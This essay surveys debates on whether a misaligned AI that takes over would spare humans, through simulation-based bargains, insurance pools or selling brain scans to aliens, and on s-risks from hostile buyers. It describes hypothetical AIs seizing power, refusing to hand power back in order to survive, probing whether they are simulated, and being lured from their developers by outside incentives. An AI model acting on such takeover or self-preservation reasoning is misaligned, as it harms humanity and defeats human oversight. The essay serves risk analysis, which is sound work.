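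Suppose humans win with chance *p* and then run *s* simulations, while a victorious AI runs *n*. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, there are *ps* human simulations, (1 − *p*)*n* of the AI's, and 1 − *p* real takeovers. The young AI's probability of being in a human simulation is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(*n* + 1)).

Suppose humans have a small chance *p* of winning and would run *s* simulations if they won. To lower the young AI's credence that it is in a human simulation to some small number *p*′, a victorious AI would need to run about *n* = *sp*/*p*′ simulations of its own. For example, if humans have a 1% chance of winning and would run a million simulations, the young AI would be 99.99% sure that it was in a human simulation if the victorious AI ran none. Lowering that to 0.1% would take about 1,000,000 × 0.01 / 0.001, or 10 million, simulations.

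Matolcsi answered that running the simulations is the lesser burden, because the AI also has to offer the copies inside them enough to outbid humanity. He thinks this would be hard for an AI, or any other rival, that values planets in proportion to their number.

The same example supports him. Suppose humans give 10 planets to each simulated AI that spares Earth, and the victorious AI gives its copies nothing.

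| Where the young AI might be | Weight | Effect of sparing Earth |
|---|---|---|
| A human simulation | 10,000 | Gains 10 planets |
| A real takeover | about 1 | Loses 1 planet |
| One of its own later simulations | about 10 million | None |

By sparing Earth, the young AI gains 100,000 weighted planets and loses one. The 10 million extra simulations make it nearly certain that the young AI isn't in a human simulation, but they reduce the probability that its world is real by the same factor, so the comparison doesn't change. To change the result, the victorious AI would have to give about a hundredth of a planet to every copy that takes Earth, or about 100,000 planets in total, to persuade its younger self to take one planet.

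An AI that wants paperclips wherever they are would give up nothing by letting its copies have planets, because the copies would turn them into paperclips too. But the planets would not reward its younger self, because the victorious AI would have made them into paperclips anyway. They would work as an incentive only if the victorious AI left them bare whenever a copy spared Earth, and it has no reason to do that.

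Bushnaq himself doubted that an arms race of simulations would happen. He expected a paperclip-maker with a good decision theory to do whatever leads to the most paperclips, however many times somebody simulates it. Its choice should depend on humanity's chance of winning and how many extra paperclips humans would offer. He compared this to Alice and Bob settling a fight over a pie. If Alice would almost certainly win, Bob can expect a small slice in proportion to his chance, and simulating Alice many times won't get him a larger one. Bushnaq saw no reason why humanity's slice should be enough for a billion years on Earth rather than a year or an hour.

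Humans must offer the same amount as they would without simulations. If they have a 1% chance of winning, they must offer roughly a hundred times what the AI gives up. For a year's delay with no aliens nearby, that is about one part in fifty million of their universe. Matolcsi thinks people would give that much. Greenblatt thought that one part in a hundred million of expected resources should be enough to keep humans from being killed.

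Soares agreed with Bushnaq that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about the universe beyond its senses, and he later argued that simulators might as well stop disguising their offer and buy the humans openly. Matolcsi accepts that an AI maximizing expected planets would value a million simulations with a payment of ten planets each the same as one simulation with a payment of ten million. He would still run the million, because the first AI to take over might not reason that well, and spreading the same payment over more simulations takes almost no extra resources.

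### AIs that are cheap to please

Matolcsi's answer to Bushnaq doesn't work for an AI that only wants to survive. A copy can survive on a single server, so a victorious AI could promise a long life to every simulated version of its younger self and would need almost no resources to keep that promise. Matolcsi anticipated this problem in his original post and wrote that he did not know how to reason about it.

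For such an AI, he had proposed a more ambitious deal. If it hands power to a successor aligned with humanity, the simulators guarantee its survival. If it only spares the humans, it has a 50% chance of survival, and if it harms them, at most a 25% chance. Let *h* be the AI's probability of being in a human simulation and *a* its probability of being in one of its own. Suppose its own simulations preserve only copies that keep power, and that in the real world it would survive either way. Compared with only sparing the humans, handing over power then raises its chance of survival by *h*/2 and lowers it by *a*, so it will hand over power only if *h* is more than twice *a*. A modest number of its own simulations would therefore be enough to make it keep power.

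Asking the AI only to spare the humans is safer. Sparing them raises its chance of survival by at least a quarter in human simulations and loses it nothing in its own simulations, unless it is required to harm humans there. Matolcsi also concluded that this smaller deal would survive.

Other simulators can also make promises that take few resources to keep. Once an AI has everything it wants, a larger offer adds nothing, so where two requests conflict it should follow the more likely simulator. In the earlier example, if the friendly simulators and the rival both guaranteed survival, the AI would follow the rival, whose probability is 30% against their 20%. Humans could no longer make up for a lower probability by offering more.

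Researchers have begun to worry about the same weakness in AIs that developers still control. In February 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research published *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* He followed it in May with *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, about AIs that want things like reward or continued deployment. He warned that many of them would want so little that other misaligned AIs, or humans trying to take power, could easily pull them away from their developers. They might even respond to remote incentives from someone with no access to the AI project. An outsider who can offer such incentives is in the same position as a rival simulator, and can win the AI over without vast resources.

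Humans may have a head start, though. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, considers an AI that follows causal decision theory and can read humans' promise to simulate and reward it. Distant agents might like to outbid humans, but they have no reason to reward the AI until it checks whether they do, and a causal AI has no reason to start checking. Humans would then be the only bidders at first, and could ask the AI to become an agent that rivals' offers can't sway. Matolcsi similarly guessed, in his exchange with commenters, that the AI would plausibly think of human simulators first, so humans would get their concessions before it made any worse deals.

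The head start depends on the AI being clever enough to take a written promise about simulations seriously, but not so clever that it wonders who else might be running them. Soares gave his corkscrew example in one sentence, and an AI trained on the internet could read both that sentence and Matolcsi's promise.

### When the AI cannot trust its own reasoning

Soares expects an AI to recognize when it is in the real world. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, and an AI could test for that with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. It might also watch how the stock market reacts to superintelligent trades, which would be hard to fake without simulating a great many human brains.

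Matolcsi was answering people who hoped to fool an AI with simulations they could build themselves. The simulators he described would own much of a universe, so they could run the test on a physical planet under a sky of fake stars. The AI couldn't know what kinds of computation were possible outside the test. He also suggested tampering with a simulated AI's estimate of how likely humans were to solve alignment. A real AI that calculated a very low chance then couldn't trust the result. He was not sure it is permissible to do this to a mind.

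The simulators in *Karma Tests* would tamper much further, editing an AI's mind so that mathematics and logic themselves seemed to show that AIs like it always win. They would then watch how it treated those weaker than itself and give it more resources if it was kind. A real AI could never be sure it wasn't in such a test, so it might set aside a billionth of the universe for weaker creatures just in case. One commenter objected that a powerful civilization with no alignment problem left to solve has no reason to develop these tests. The reply was that any party to a conflict has a motive to run them if it fears losing completely.

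Matolcsi's objection was that rival simulators might want an AI to be kind to different things. They might care about humans, octopuses, or even rocks, if they are crystal people who hate to see rocks broken. The post recommends kindness to all weaker agents, since there is room for everyone among 10²² stars. But Matolcsi pointed out that if the AI relaxes what it means by "agent" and "existing", there soon isn't enough room. He doubted that an AI unsure of logic itself could conclude that its simulators were especially likely to want kindness to existing agents. The same doubt that makes an AI more willing to believe in simulators also makes it harder for the AI to work out which ones to please.

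He now prefers to start with a small group whose members can identify one another. The first deals would be among the winners of the AI race in branches that have split apart since ChatGPT came out, and these winners could later bargain together with more distant parties. Each winner would know roughly who the others were and what they might want. The group would include misaligned AIs as well as humans, so humans would still have rivals, but far fewer.

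## The sale of stored human minds to aliens

An AI that scans people's brains before it takes Earth apart doesn't need to know yet who might want the scans. If it later meets another civilization in its own universe, the two can communicate, so it can sell the scans through ordinary trade. Soares expects such sales to matter more than simulations or an insurance pool. He compared hoping for distant rescuers to hoping, after a car crash, to wake up in a simulation run to rescue crash victims. It could happen, but people in crashes mostly expect to wake up injured or not wake up.

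### From takeover to sale

In 2022, Soares described a scenario in which an AI that wants paperclips kills everyone, but scans their brains first in case it someday meets aliens who would give it paperclips for the scans. If it meets friendly aliens, they buy the scans and set aside a small part of their territory where the people can live again. Soares thought that humans with an aligned AI might do the same for a species whose own AI had wiped it out.

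A critic commenting on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* quoted Yudkowsky as saying that he sometimes mentions the possibility of being "stored and sold to aliens a billion years later". Yudkowsky thought this covered nearly all the hopes and fears that belong in the discussion, without the stranger ideas that he doesn't expect most people to reason about correctly. The critic replied that readers should give less weight to a writer who simplifies on purpose, but agreed that if an AI devotes any resources to humans, uploading them looks far more efficient than saving the physical Earth.

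A sale at the border between the AI's territory and the aliens' doesn't require acausal trade. The buyer can ask the AI what it wants and pay in exactly that, whereas distant rescuers have to spread their payment over every goal a misaligned AI might have. Both parties are also in the same branch, so a star offered as payment counts as a full star, with no discount for branch weight. Even an AI that follows causal decision theory would take the deal.

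Soares therefore recommended that anyone hoping for rescue through trade think about this version. The hope doesn't depend on acausal trade, which adds a complication, and he thought people were likely to be too optimistic about it. A sale also makes it easier to see that the aliens may not be nice. The same worry applies to rescuers in other branches, but people tend to lose sight of it among the details of the trade. He also didn't count the sale as a bargain between humans and the AI. Humans would have lost everything within their reach and would be relying on the "competence and compassion of aliens".

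Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky thinks the possibility weakens their warnings about AI. Soares is often happy to add that the AI might sell your brain scan to aliens, but he objects to saying so every time. He compared this to always adding "unless it turns out that nobody can die" after telling people that a seatbelt lowers their chance of dying. The online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the same attitude to unlikely survival scenarios in general. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, which is part of that material, compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might just manage to save the friend, who would be left paralyzed from the neck down, but nobody would think the shout had been misleading.

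### What it takes to keep the records

Nobody knows how detailed a record would have to be to bring a person back, but a rough calculation shows that storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. A brain has up to about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If the AI stores 100 bytes for each synapse, it needs 10¹⁷ bytes per person, or 8 × 10²⁶ bytes for eight billion people. At a million silicon atoms per bit, the archive would weigh about 300,000 tonnes. The data must also survive a very long wait. If 24 of every 25 bytes are there only to repair damage to the rest, the archive would weigh 7.5 million tonnes, roughly a quadrillionth of Earth's mass, and would fit in a cube about 150 metres on a side.

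The AI would also need somewhere safe to store the records. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* considers the Moon and cratons, the oldest and most stable parts of the continents. An AI that has used up Earth could send copies out with its probes instead. The goods would probably be records and not people living on an untouched Earth, because a sale could well come after complex plants and animals have disappeared. According to the paper, that will happen in about 600 million years, as carbon dioxide levels fall.

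Keeping people alive somewhere else would take more resources, though still very little by the AI's standards. Yudkowsky noted that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Over a billion years, that equals about a minute of the Sun's output. One forum commenter estimated that a space station with an apartment for everyone would take a thousand cubic kilometres of material, about a billionth of Earth's volume.

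Making the records is the harder part. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt guessed that running the uploads later would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe, and that much of the effort of saving people this way would go into preserving them in the first place. An AI that has only just taken over may not be able to scan billions of brains quickly. It could keep people alive until scanning becomes easy, but then it would have to work around them while it builds its first factories. It could also freeze or chemically preserve the brains and scan them later. Eight billion brains weigh only about 11 million tonnes, but the AI would have to get to each one soon after death, when it has more urgent uses for its machines.

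The AI might not store everyone's mind. A buyer who is curious about humans might be satisfied with a few thousand minds, and only a buyer who cares about the particular people who died has a reason to want them all. How many people the AI saves would then depend on its guess, in the first days after the takeover, about what aliens might want a billion years later.

### When keeping them would pay

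The AI also has to guess whether there will be any aliens to sell to. Soares, like Matolcsi, puts the nearest expanding aliens more than 100 million light-years away, and he thinks a civilization starting from Earth could claim a sphere of space about 250 million light-years in radius before running into them. In 2022, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that "grabby" aliens, his term for civilizations that keep expanding and visibly change whatever they take over, arise about once per million galaxies and spread at about half the speed of light. He estimated that humans would meet them in roughly a billion years if humans started expanding too, which fits Yudkowsky's phrase. But Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that so little is known about how life and intelligence begin that there may well be nobody else in the observable universe.

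A neighbor might also have no interest in buying human minds. Soares has guessed that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If the AI selling the minds meets another misaligned AI at the border of its territory, that AI would rather use its resources for its own goal, such as making paperclips, than trade them for the minds.

If scanning didn't slow the AI down, a price of one star would justify storing the archive even if the chance of a sale were one in a hundred billion billion, because the archive's mass is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ of the Sun's. But with a delay, the chance of a sale would matter. A sphere 250 million light-years in radius contains something like 10¹⁶ stars. At Matolcsi's upper estimate of the loss from delay, one part in a hundred million each year, the AI would lose 100 million of those stars a year, or about three every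 second.

Let *q* be the chance of a sale, *P* the price in stars, and *D* the delay from scanning in seconds. Keeping the records is worthwhile when *qP* is greater than about 3*D*. One forum commenter guessed that an AI has a 10% chance of meeting aliens and that, if it does, there is a 10% chance that having preserved humans would make a difference. Taking *q* as 1% on that basis gives the following limits.

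| Price for the stored minds | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 3 thousandths of a second |
| 1,000 stars | 3 seconds |
| 1 million stars | about 50 minutes |
| 1 billion stars | about 5 weeks |

A single star, the price Soares usually mentions, would therefore justify the scans only if the AI could make them with equipment it had no other use for. A billion stars would justify much more effort. That is one ten-millionth of a territory with 10¹⁶ stars, as much as Matolcsi hopes humans would pay. Whether aliens would be as generous is unknown.

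The AI could also sell the same minds to several neighbors, since, as Greenblatt pointed out, uploads can be copied for free. This gives the AI more reason to keep the records, but it also means that when a friendly buyer gets a copy, others can still get one too.

Greenblatt also raised the possibility that an AI might care less about things that happen later. Even slight impatience could ruin the sale. If the AI valued a star one ten-millionth less for each year it had to wait, a star a billion years away would be worth less to it than 10⁻⁴³ of a star today, and even the 150-metre cube would not be worth storing.

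A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compared humans to an inherited art object. Keeping it takes up a corner of the house and costs perhaps a dollar a year, and there is a small chance that someone will turn up who values it much more than that. Throwing it away also gives other people a reason not to trust you with their art. The commenter thought that alien AIs would look at how Earth's AI had treated its makers before deciding whether to deal with it. Others doubted that destroying humans would count against the AI. One said that to a superintelligence humans are a kind of rock, unable to negotiate, so destroying them breaks no bargain. The reply was that the aliens' AIs might worry about being in the humans' position themselves someday. On this view, the AI has a reason to keep some humans even if nobody wants to buy them, at least until it knows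 whether it has neighbors, which might take millions of years.

### How an offer made in a simulation becomes a sale

Soares opened the 2024 debate with an argument he later withdrew, that rescuers can't tell real fallen civilizations from invented ones, rather than with the argument that simulations come down to sales. He compared the problem to a box of gas that was once squeezed into a corner and has since spread out. It is easy to make up a plausible arrangement of the particles, but almost none of those arrangements would go back into the corner if time ran backwards, so almost none of them could be the real one. Simulators could similarly make up plausible AIs forever without hitting on the real ones. A real AI should then be nearly certain that it is real, and have little interest in offers made to simulated ones.

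Matolcsi answered that the AI has the same difficulty, because it can't tell which worlds physics would really produce either. Suppose half of evolved species succeed at alignment, and each of those runs two simulations of an AI takeover. For every real AI that takes over, there are two simulated ones, so an AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being simulated. Learning that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared and that its makers have two eyes gives it no reason to change that estimate, unless it can tell whether such facts are more common in real worlds or in simulated ones.

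After a long and increasingly frustrated exchange, Matolcsi offered to bet Soares $100 on which of them a panel of judges would side with. Soares accepted, but he changed his mind on two points while they were settling the terms in a private document, so the judges never had to decide. He accepted that simulators don't need to invent anything. They can watch for life evolving in their own territory, wait for one of those species to launch a misaligned AI, and make their offer to that AI. He also accepted that AIs should take the simulators' offers even if the simulated worlds are invented, as long as an AI can't tell them from real ones. Misaligned AIs as a group then end up with more of the universe, so each of them can expect more.

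Once the simulators are watching a real planet, though, Soares could see no reason for them to hide. Instead of staying hidden until the AI has given its makers one star and then rewarding it with two, they could introduce themselves, buy the makers for one star, and give them a second star to live on.

| | Hidden test | Open purchase |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | gives up 1 star and receives 2 | receives 1 star |
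| Its makers | have 1 star | have 1 star |
| The buyer | pays 2 stars | pays 2 stars |

Everybody ends up with the same amount either way. The only condition is that the AI can predict somebody might want to buy its makers, and so keeps copies of them. Soares concluded that Matolcsi's scheme was a more elaborate form of what he already expected.

Another commenter thought Soares had conceded too much. The commenter argued that an ideal reasoner would expect most simulations to differ noticeably from the real world, so seeing no such differences would be strong evidence that its world was real. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool in practice, but replied that simulators would then lose most of their buying power except over species that really had evolved near them, which again leaves local aliens as the buyers.

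The table counts stars but omits that a hidden test can reward the AI for how it treats its makers from the first day. Matolcsi would give ten planets for humans left alive and free, but only two for uploads. Aliens who arrive a billion years later can also reward an AI for having kept living people, but the AI has to anticipate that during its takeover, when sparing them is hardest. An AI that expects a buyer to accept records has much less reason to let anyone live.

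Matolcsi welcomed the concession, but still wanted humans to run simulations of invented civilizations as well as buying real ones. He would prefer the inhabitants to have no experiences, or to be played by actors from outside. An AI that keeps brain scans only to sell them might eventually learn that no friendly aliens are within its reach, and would then have no reason to keep them. If it knows that civilizations also run simulations, it has to consider that its empty universe may be simulated. Matolcsi said that this disagreement was perhaps not very important. It would become important if Sandberg, Drexler and Ord are right to suspect that nobody is out there, because no sale could then take place.

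### Whim and contract

Soares finds it useful to think about a sale mainly because it directs attention to the buyers and their reasons for buying. Some aliens might buy humans under a kind of contract. Matolcsi came to describe his plan this way, as an insurance pool that civilizations join before they know how they will fare. A buyer in the pool has some reason to ask what the rescued people would have wanted, since it is honoring a deal that was supposed to be worth making from their side. Other aliens might buy humans because they feel like it, and then the humans get whatever the aliens had in mind.

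Soares judged which motive is more common from how people talk about finding aliens whom an AI has killed. People say they would buy them, give them nice things and teach them the meaning of friendship, and they don't usually add that they would do so only if those aliens would have done the same for humans. Soares took this as a sign that the impulse comes from caring about other creatures in general, not from a binding agreement. If humans would buy aliens without such an agreement, aliens would probably have their own reasons to buy humans. After a long argument with Soares, Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than trade or insurance to secure human survival. Greenblatt's wild guess was that insurance had a 35% chance of mattering, or 20% for someone with Soares's views about how likely humanity is to fail.

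Soares's example is less gloomy than the point he uses it to make, because the humans in it treat the dead aliens well despite having no contract with them. He worries about how many other motives there could be. He thinks that many parties would have some use for a human mind, and that few of them are humanity's friends. He also doubts that aliens who wanted to help would manage to give humans what they would want after careful thought. They might instead give each person freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people would not survive.

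Soares conceded that his earlier arguments had wrongly implied that the share of aliens acting on a contract is vanishingly small. He still thinks that alien whim is a serious competitor to alien contracts, and that any future humans got from such a sale would more likely be weird than nice. He mostly advises people to expect oblivion after a takeover, or "some weird shit" if they insist on expecting something else.

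## Buyers with strange or hostile preferences about humans

A bidder that offers more for humans than for the same mass of rock must want something only humans can provide, which might be their happiness, their company, information about them, or their suffering.

### Who would pay extra for a human

Human-descended civilizations have the most obvious motive, since they would be rescuing their own kind. Soares wrote in 2022 that he didn't expect humanity's distant descendants to treat aliens cruelly either, even aliens too weak to fight back, since people have come to care about a wider range of creatures over time.

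Even a well-meaning buyer might not leave people as they are. Soares discussed this in 2023 with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who gives lower odds than Soares that AI will kill everyone, in the comments on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares pointed out that humans who decided to preserve the environment might change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. A party that preserved humanity in the same spirit might end up with an improved imitation of it, which Soares doesn't count as survival.

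A free society that lets Matolcsi's small faction spend planets on rescuing strangers might also let a few others acquire humans for worse reasons. Such a society would need rules about what owners may do, like the one in Matolcsi's offer that forbids the AI from torturing sentient beings on the ten planets it receives.

AIs trained on human data may also have strong wishes about humans. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi called this "unacceptable goals" and thought it was more likely to make his plan fail than having too many possible simulators. If the AI only wanted to fill space with rats on heroin, human descendants could make the same deal with it as with a paperclip-maker. But it might want something so bad that giving it ten planets would be an atrocity, or it might have plans for the people of its own world. Matolcsi would then try to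 negotiate a substitute. For example, an AI that loved fox-hunting could get thirty planets instead of ten if it agreed to hunt robot foxes that feel nothing. He admits there may be no acceptable compromise with some AIs.

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is an 8% chance that many people die because the AIs actively want to kill humans or do something equivalent, and a 4% chance that this causes extinction. He counts it as death if an AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. His estimates are low because he thinks an AI, on reflection, would probably want something less specific than a particular fate for the humans who happen to be alive.

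One commenter objected that if tiny motivations are enough to make an AI save humans, tiny motivations to do something else with Earth should matter too. An AI might want to make the planet more beautiful, more law-abiding, or full of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt agreed that he couldn't discount such motivations, but said the AI could satisfy them and still keep humans alive using few resources.

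Strange or hostile preferences about humans matter most when the AI that holds Earth has them, because it would want more in return for giving up people it has plans for. An AI in a nearby branch with the same preferences has probably taken over its own Earth, with nearly the same people on it, so it has little reason to trade for ours.

Aliens don't already have humans, and some might want a few for a collection. One commenter on Soares's post asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that because there are more aliens, some may care even if the average one doesn't. By the same reasoning, having more possible buyers makes it more likely that one of them wants humans for any given purpose, whether kind or cruel.

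Other aliens might want humans for research. Real human minds would be useful data for anyone simulating how humans come to build misaligned AIs, as Matolcsi's buyers would. Researchers could put people through the same disaster thousands of times without disliking them.

Some buyers may also want to change humans for the humans' own good. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), humans meet the Superhappies, aliens who bear them no ill will but are horrified by pain and want to rid everyone of it. The Superhappies propose to alter humans so that they no longer feel pain, embarrassment or heartbreak, and to adopt some human values themselves in return. In one ending, they change humanity. In the other, a human crew blows up a star, killing billions of people, to stop the Superhappies from reaching everyone else. Soares has raised the same possibility about stored minds, which aliens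 might distort before running them again.

Finally, some parties might want humans to suffer. A sadist enjoys anyone's suffering, while a punisher wants particular people to suffer for something they did. In a 2011 analysis of what contact with aliens might bring, Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman considered something close to the punisher, aliens with impartial ethics who would harm humanity to protect other life from it. They also considered selfish aliens who would eat, enslave or attack humans.

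### How kind aliens are likely to be

Baum and his co-authors sorted these possibilities without estimating how likely they were. In 2022, Soares offered some guesses, which he stressed were rough. He thought that many aliens would trade with humans grudgingly and would kill them if humans were weaker, and that a smaller share would be friendly. He expected conscious, sadistic aliens to be fairly rare, but noted that humans are one species with both traits and that nobody can be confident after seeing only one species.

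Soares also put the odds at two or three to one against consciousness being common among advanced aliens, with a one in four chance that his whole picture was badly mistaken. He expected both the best and the worst alien civilizations to be conscious, because conscious species are more likely to have goals that involve experiences. An unconscious species might buy humans without caring how they feel.

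He gave a 50% chance that, if humans never built superintelligence, evolved aliens would eventually take over humanity's part of the universe, a 30% chance that a misaligned alien AI would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep it. His combined odds imply about a 3% chance of an outcome worse than an empty universe, and less than half a percent for one about as bad as physics allows. But he was rating the winners' use of their territory as a whole. A civilization could fill galaxies with happy lives and still keep a few billion miserable humans in a zoo, so these odds are a poor guide to what would happen to stored minds.

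In 2023, Christiano understood Yudkowsky to think that aliens have perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and that AIs made by machine learning have almost none, because human kindness came from a series of evolutionary accidents. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion. If about ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, he argued, other species probably had some such influences too, and a larger number of influences tends to average out more. He said he had no idea what conditions make evolved creatures kind. One commenter said his argument had raised their estimate for aliens to somewhat above 5%.

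Soares replied that even humans are not kind in Christiano's sense of helping weaker creatures get what those creatures want. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Christiano thought that ordinary people trying to help someone would notice if that person hated the help, and would try something else. Soares worried more about people who agree to each step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start. A kind alien that bought a human mind could make this mistake even if it never overruled the person.

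### Dai's objection to hopeful talk

In September 2024, LessWrong writer Zack M. Davis complained in a comment on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Yudkowsky had not answered Christiano's argument that superintelligences might care about humans a little. Davis added that such care might not be comforting, citing the Superhappies, who care about humans but not in the way humans want.

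Wei Dai was more bothered by Christiano, and by Carl Shulman, a researcher who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's argument. Dai complained that they talk about AIs keeping people alive but either leave out s-risks or mention them so vaguely that readers easily miss them. Davis asked whether the remark about the Superhappies should have been scarier. Dai said yes, much scarier, because what the Superhappies offer sounds better than death, or at least no worse, and the concern was outcomes worse than death. Dai later clarified that this was not a request to frighten people, who might be unable to cope with the idea. Dai raises the subject only to balance claims that AIs will care a little about humans and therefore keep them alive.

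The disagreement went back to 2023, when Christiano argued that an AI would only need to spend about a trillionth of its resources on the wishes of weaker creatures for humans to survive. Dai asked why the AI couldn't have other human-like preferences of the same size, such as enjoying its enemies' suffering or arbitrary power over others. For purely selfish reasons, Dai might prefer to be killed by a misaligned AI along with everyone else and take the chance of continuing as a copy elsewhere in the multiverse, but admitted to being very confused about how to think about this.

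Dai also worried that Christiano's readers would picture a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a small utopia. A takeover might then not look so bad to people who would otherwise die of old age while AI development was paused.

Christiano answered that he had only been disputing the claim that an AI would be indifferent to humans. He thought it entirely plausible that an AI would have wishes about humans that conflicted with what humans want, and his 50% estimate of the chance of death included AIs whose wishes were incompatible with human survival. But he saw much less reason for machine learning to produce spite than for evolution to, because an AI gains nothing from spite in training. He doubted that misaligned AI accounts for most s-risk, and wasn't sure that a takeover makes s-risk more likely.

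Dai suggested that AIs might learn spite by competing with one another in training, or from developers' attempts to teach them fairness or justice. Dai also thought that people should mention s-risk even if it is just as likely with aligned AI, because otherwise readers will assume that survival means a pleasant life and that aligned AI could only be better.

Christiano's point about spite is reasonable for the AI that takes over, but less reassuring about buyers, who may be evolved creatures like humans. He also thought that trade and related reasoning give an AI more reason to be kind to humans than any kindness of its own does. If he is right about that, the character of the AI's trading partners may matter more than its own.

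### Suffering as a by-product, a goal or a mistake

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor helped establish s-risk as a subject in 2016, when they argued that preventing suffering on an astronomical scale was a neglected priority. Tobias Baumann's later typology of these risks separates incidental suffering from suffering caused on purpose. Suffering is incidental when it is a by-product of the most efficient way to get something else, such as labor or information. Aliens who study humans by putting them through disasters would cause incidental suffering. Sadists and punishers would cause suffering on purpose, and so would anyone who harmed humans to gain leverage over those who care about them.

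People who study s-risks also worry about near misses, in which an AI has almost the right values. An AI that wants living, conscious humans but misunderstands what is good for them might keep them in a state they hate and never let them die, whereas one that wants only paperclips has no use for anybody who could suffer. Nearly succeeding at alignment could therefore be worse than failing completely. Aliens with almost the right idea of human welfare might pose the same danger.

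Incidental suffering may be the greatest danger for stored minds, because a kind buyer has reason to run each person once, while a researcher can run the same scan as often as the research requires. If 99 kind buyers each run one copy of a person and one researcher runs a million, about 99.99% of that person's copies are in the researcher's experiments. Philosophers disagree about whether people should expect to wake up as a given copy in proportion to the number of copies. If they should, Soares's guess that sadists are rare is little reassurance, since one researcher could run more copies than all the kind buyers combined.

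### Buyers who could make their own humans

A buyer who wants human-like minds and doesn't care whose they are has little reason to buy any. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At Yudkowsky's figure of 100 watts per person, that would power roughly 4 × 10²⁴ people, or 500 trillion copies of everyone now alive. A sadist offered eight billion stored minds in exchange for one star would get far more suffering by using the star to run people of its own.

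The sadist would need a description of humans to do this, but a basic one is small. A human genome has about three billion letters and fits in less than a gigabyte. A buyer in another branch almost certainly has a description already, since it has to be able to predict an AI that humans built. It could never receive scans of the humans on the conquered Earth, because nothing passes between branches. It could only reward the AI for doing something to them. A distant sadist that values suffering in proportion to its amount has no more reason than a staple-maker to offer more than the going rate.

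This argument fails if the buyer lacks the data, which is most likely for aliens at the border of the AI's territory. They may never have seen a human, and a purchase could let them make as many as they liked. But even if the AI had never scanned anybody, it could sell them a genome and an encyclopedia, so destroying the scans would not stop them from making humans.

The argument also fails if the buyer cares about the originals. A punisher needs them, unlike a sadist, because nobody can punish a newly made person for what somebody else did. Moralists may therefore be more dangerous buyers than sadists. They could be aliens with impartial ethics who disapprove of how humans treat other animals, or AIs that learned a distorted sense of justice in training, as Dai suggested. A punisher that wanted only one group of people in each branch could also offer a lot for them, like the party that wants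 one gold obelisk in every universe. Greenblatt finds it unclear why anybody would want to harm this powerless group of humans in particular, though he doesn't rule it out.

Buyers who want to study humans might also prefer the originals. The minds of people who evolved on Earth are evidence of what evolution produced there, whereas humans that a buyer builds from a genome depend on the buyer's guesses about how people grow up.

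Kind buyers can also make their own humans, so aliens who like the idea of happy humans don't have to pay for the dead ones. One commenter on the exchange between Soares and Christiano expected that an AI with kindness toward human-like creatures would prefer an idealized version to people as they are. Only buyers attached to the people who died would then have a reason to pay for them. Human survivors in other branches have an obvious reason to care about them, while a hostile buyer would need a grudge against people it has probably never met. This is a reason to expect offers for particular people to come mostly from friendly buyers, although researchers would be an exception.

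Refusing to sell stored minds is not much protection, however, because it does nothing for the humans whom a hostile party makes itself. Destroying the scans can at most protect the particular people in them, and even they may not be safe if a copy in another branch counts as the same person. Some of those branches will contain AIs that scanned and sold them, so destroying the scans on one Earth would reduce the total branch weight in which this happens, but not to zero.

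### Whether being sold is better than dying

What a sale adds to the world can differ from what it means for the person sold, as the following cases show.

| What the buyer wants | What the sale adds to the world | For the person sold |
|---|---|---|
| These people, living as they would choose | Good lives | Better than death |
| These people, changed to suit the buyer | Lives they might not recognize as their own | Disputed |
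| Any humans to suffer, with a description in hand | Almost no extra suffering | Worse than death |
| Any humans to suffer, without a description | The means to make them | Worse than death |
| These people punished | Suffering that would not otherwise exist | Worse than death |

Someone who cares only about total suffering can nearly ignore the case in which the buyer already has a description. But Dai was considering the selfish question of what would happen to oneself, and for the person in the scan, that case is as bad as the ones below it.

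Nobody knows in advance who the buyer will be. Let *g* be the chance of a good life after a sale and *b* the chance of a life worse than death, and suppose that the bad life is *m* times as bad as the good one is good. Being sold is better than dying if *g* is greater than *mb*. If *g* were 30% and *b* were 1%, being sold would be better than dying as long as *m* was less than 30. A hostile buyer could keep a person alive for billions of years, which could make *m* far larger than 30. But a kind buyer could do the same, which would make the good life better and lower *m*.

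Christiano and Dai differ mostly about *b*. Christiano thinks the worst outcomes are not closely tied to misaligned AI, so he treats keeping people alive mainly as good news. Dai takes those outcomes seriously enough to lean toward preferring death, at least selfishly. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought being a happy pet was better than being dead, and argued that most people have already depended on more powerful beings, their parents. Another replied that pets have no say in how their lives go.

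Soares grants that some humans might end up on an asteroid, in an alien zoo or in a distant simulation, but he hasn't tried hard to work out which is most likely. He thinks the answer matters little compared with losing the chance to fill the reachable universe with good things. He also thinks most people would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and somebody later ran a copy of their brains.

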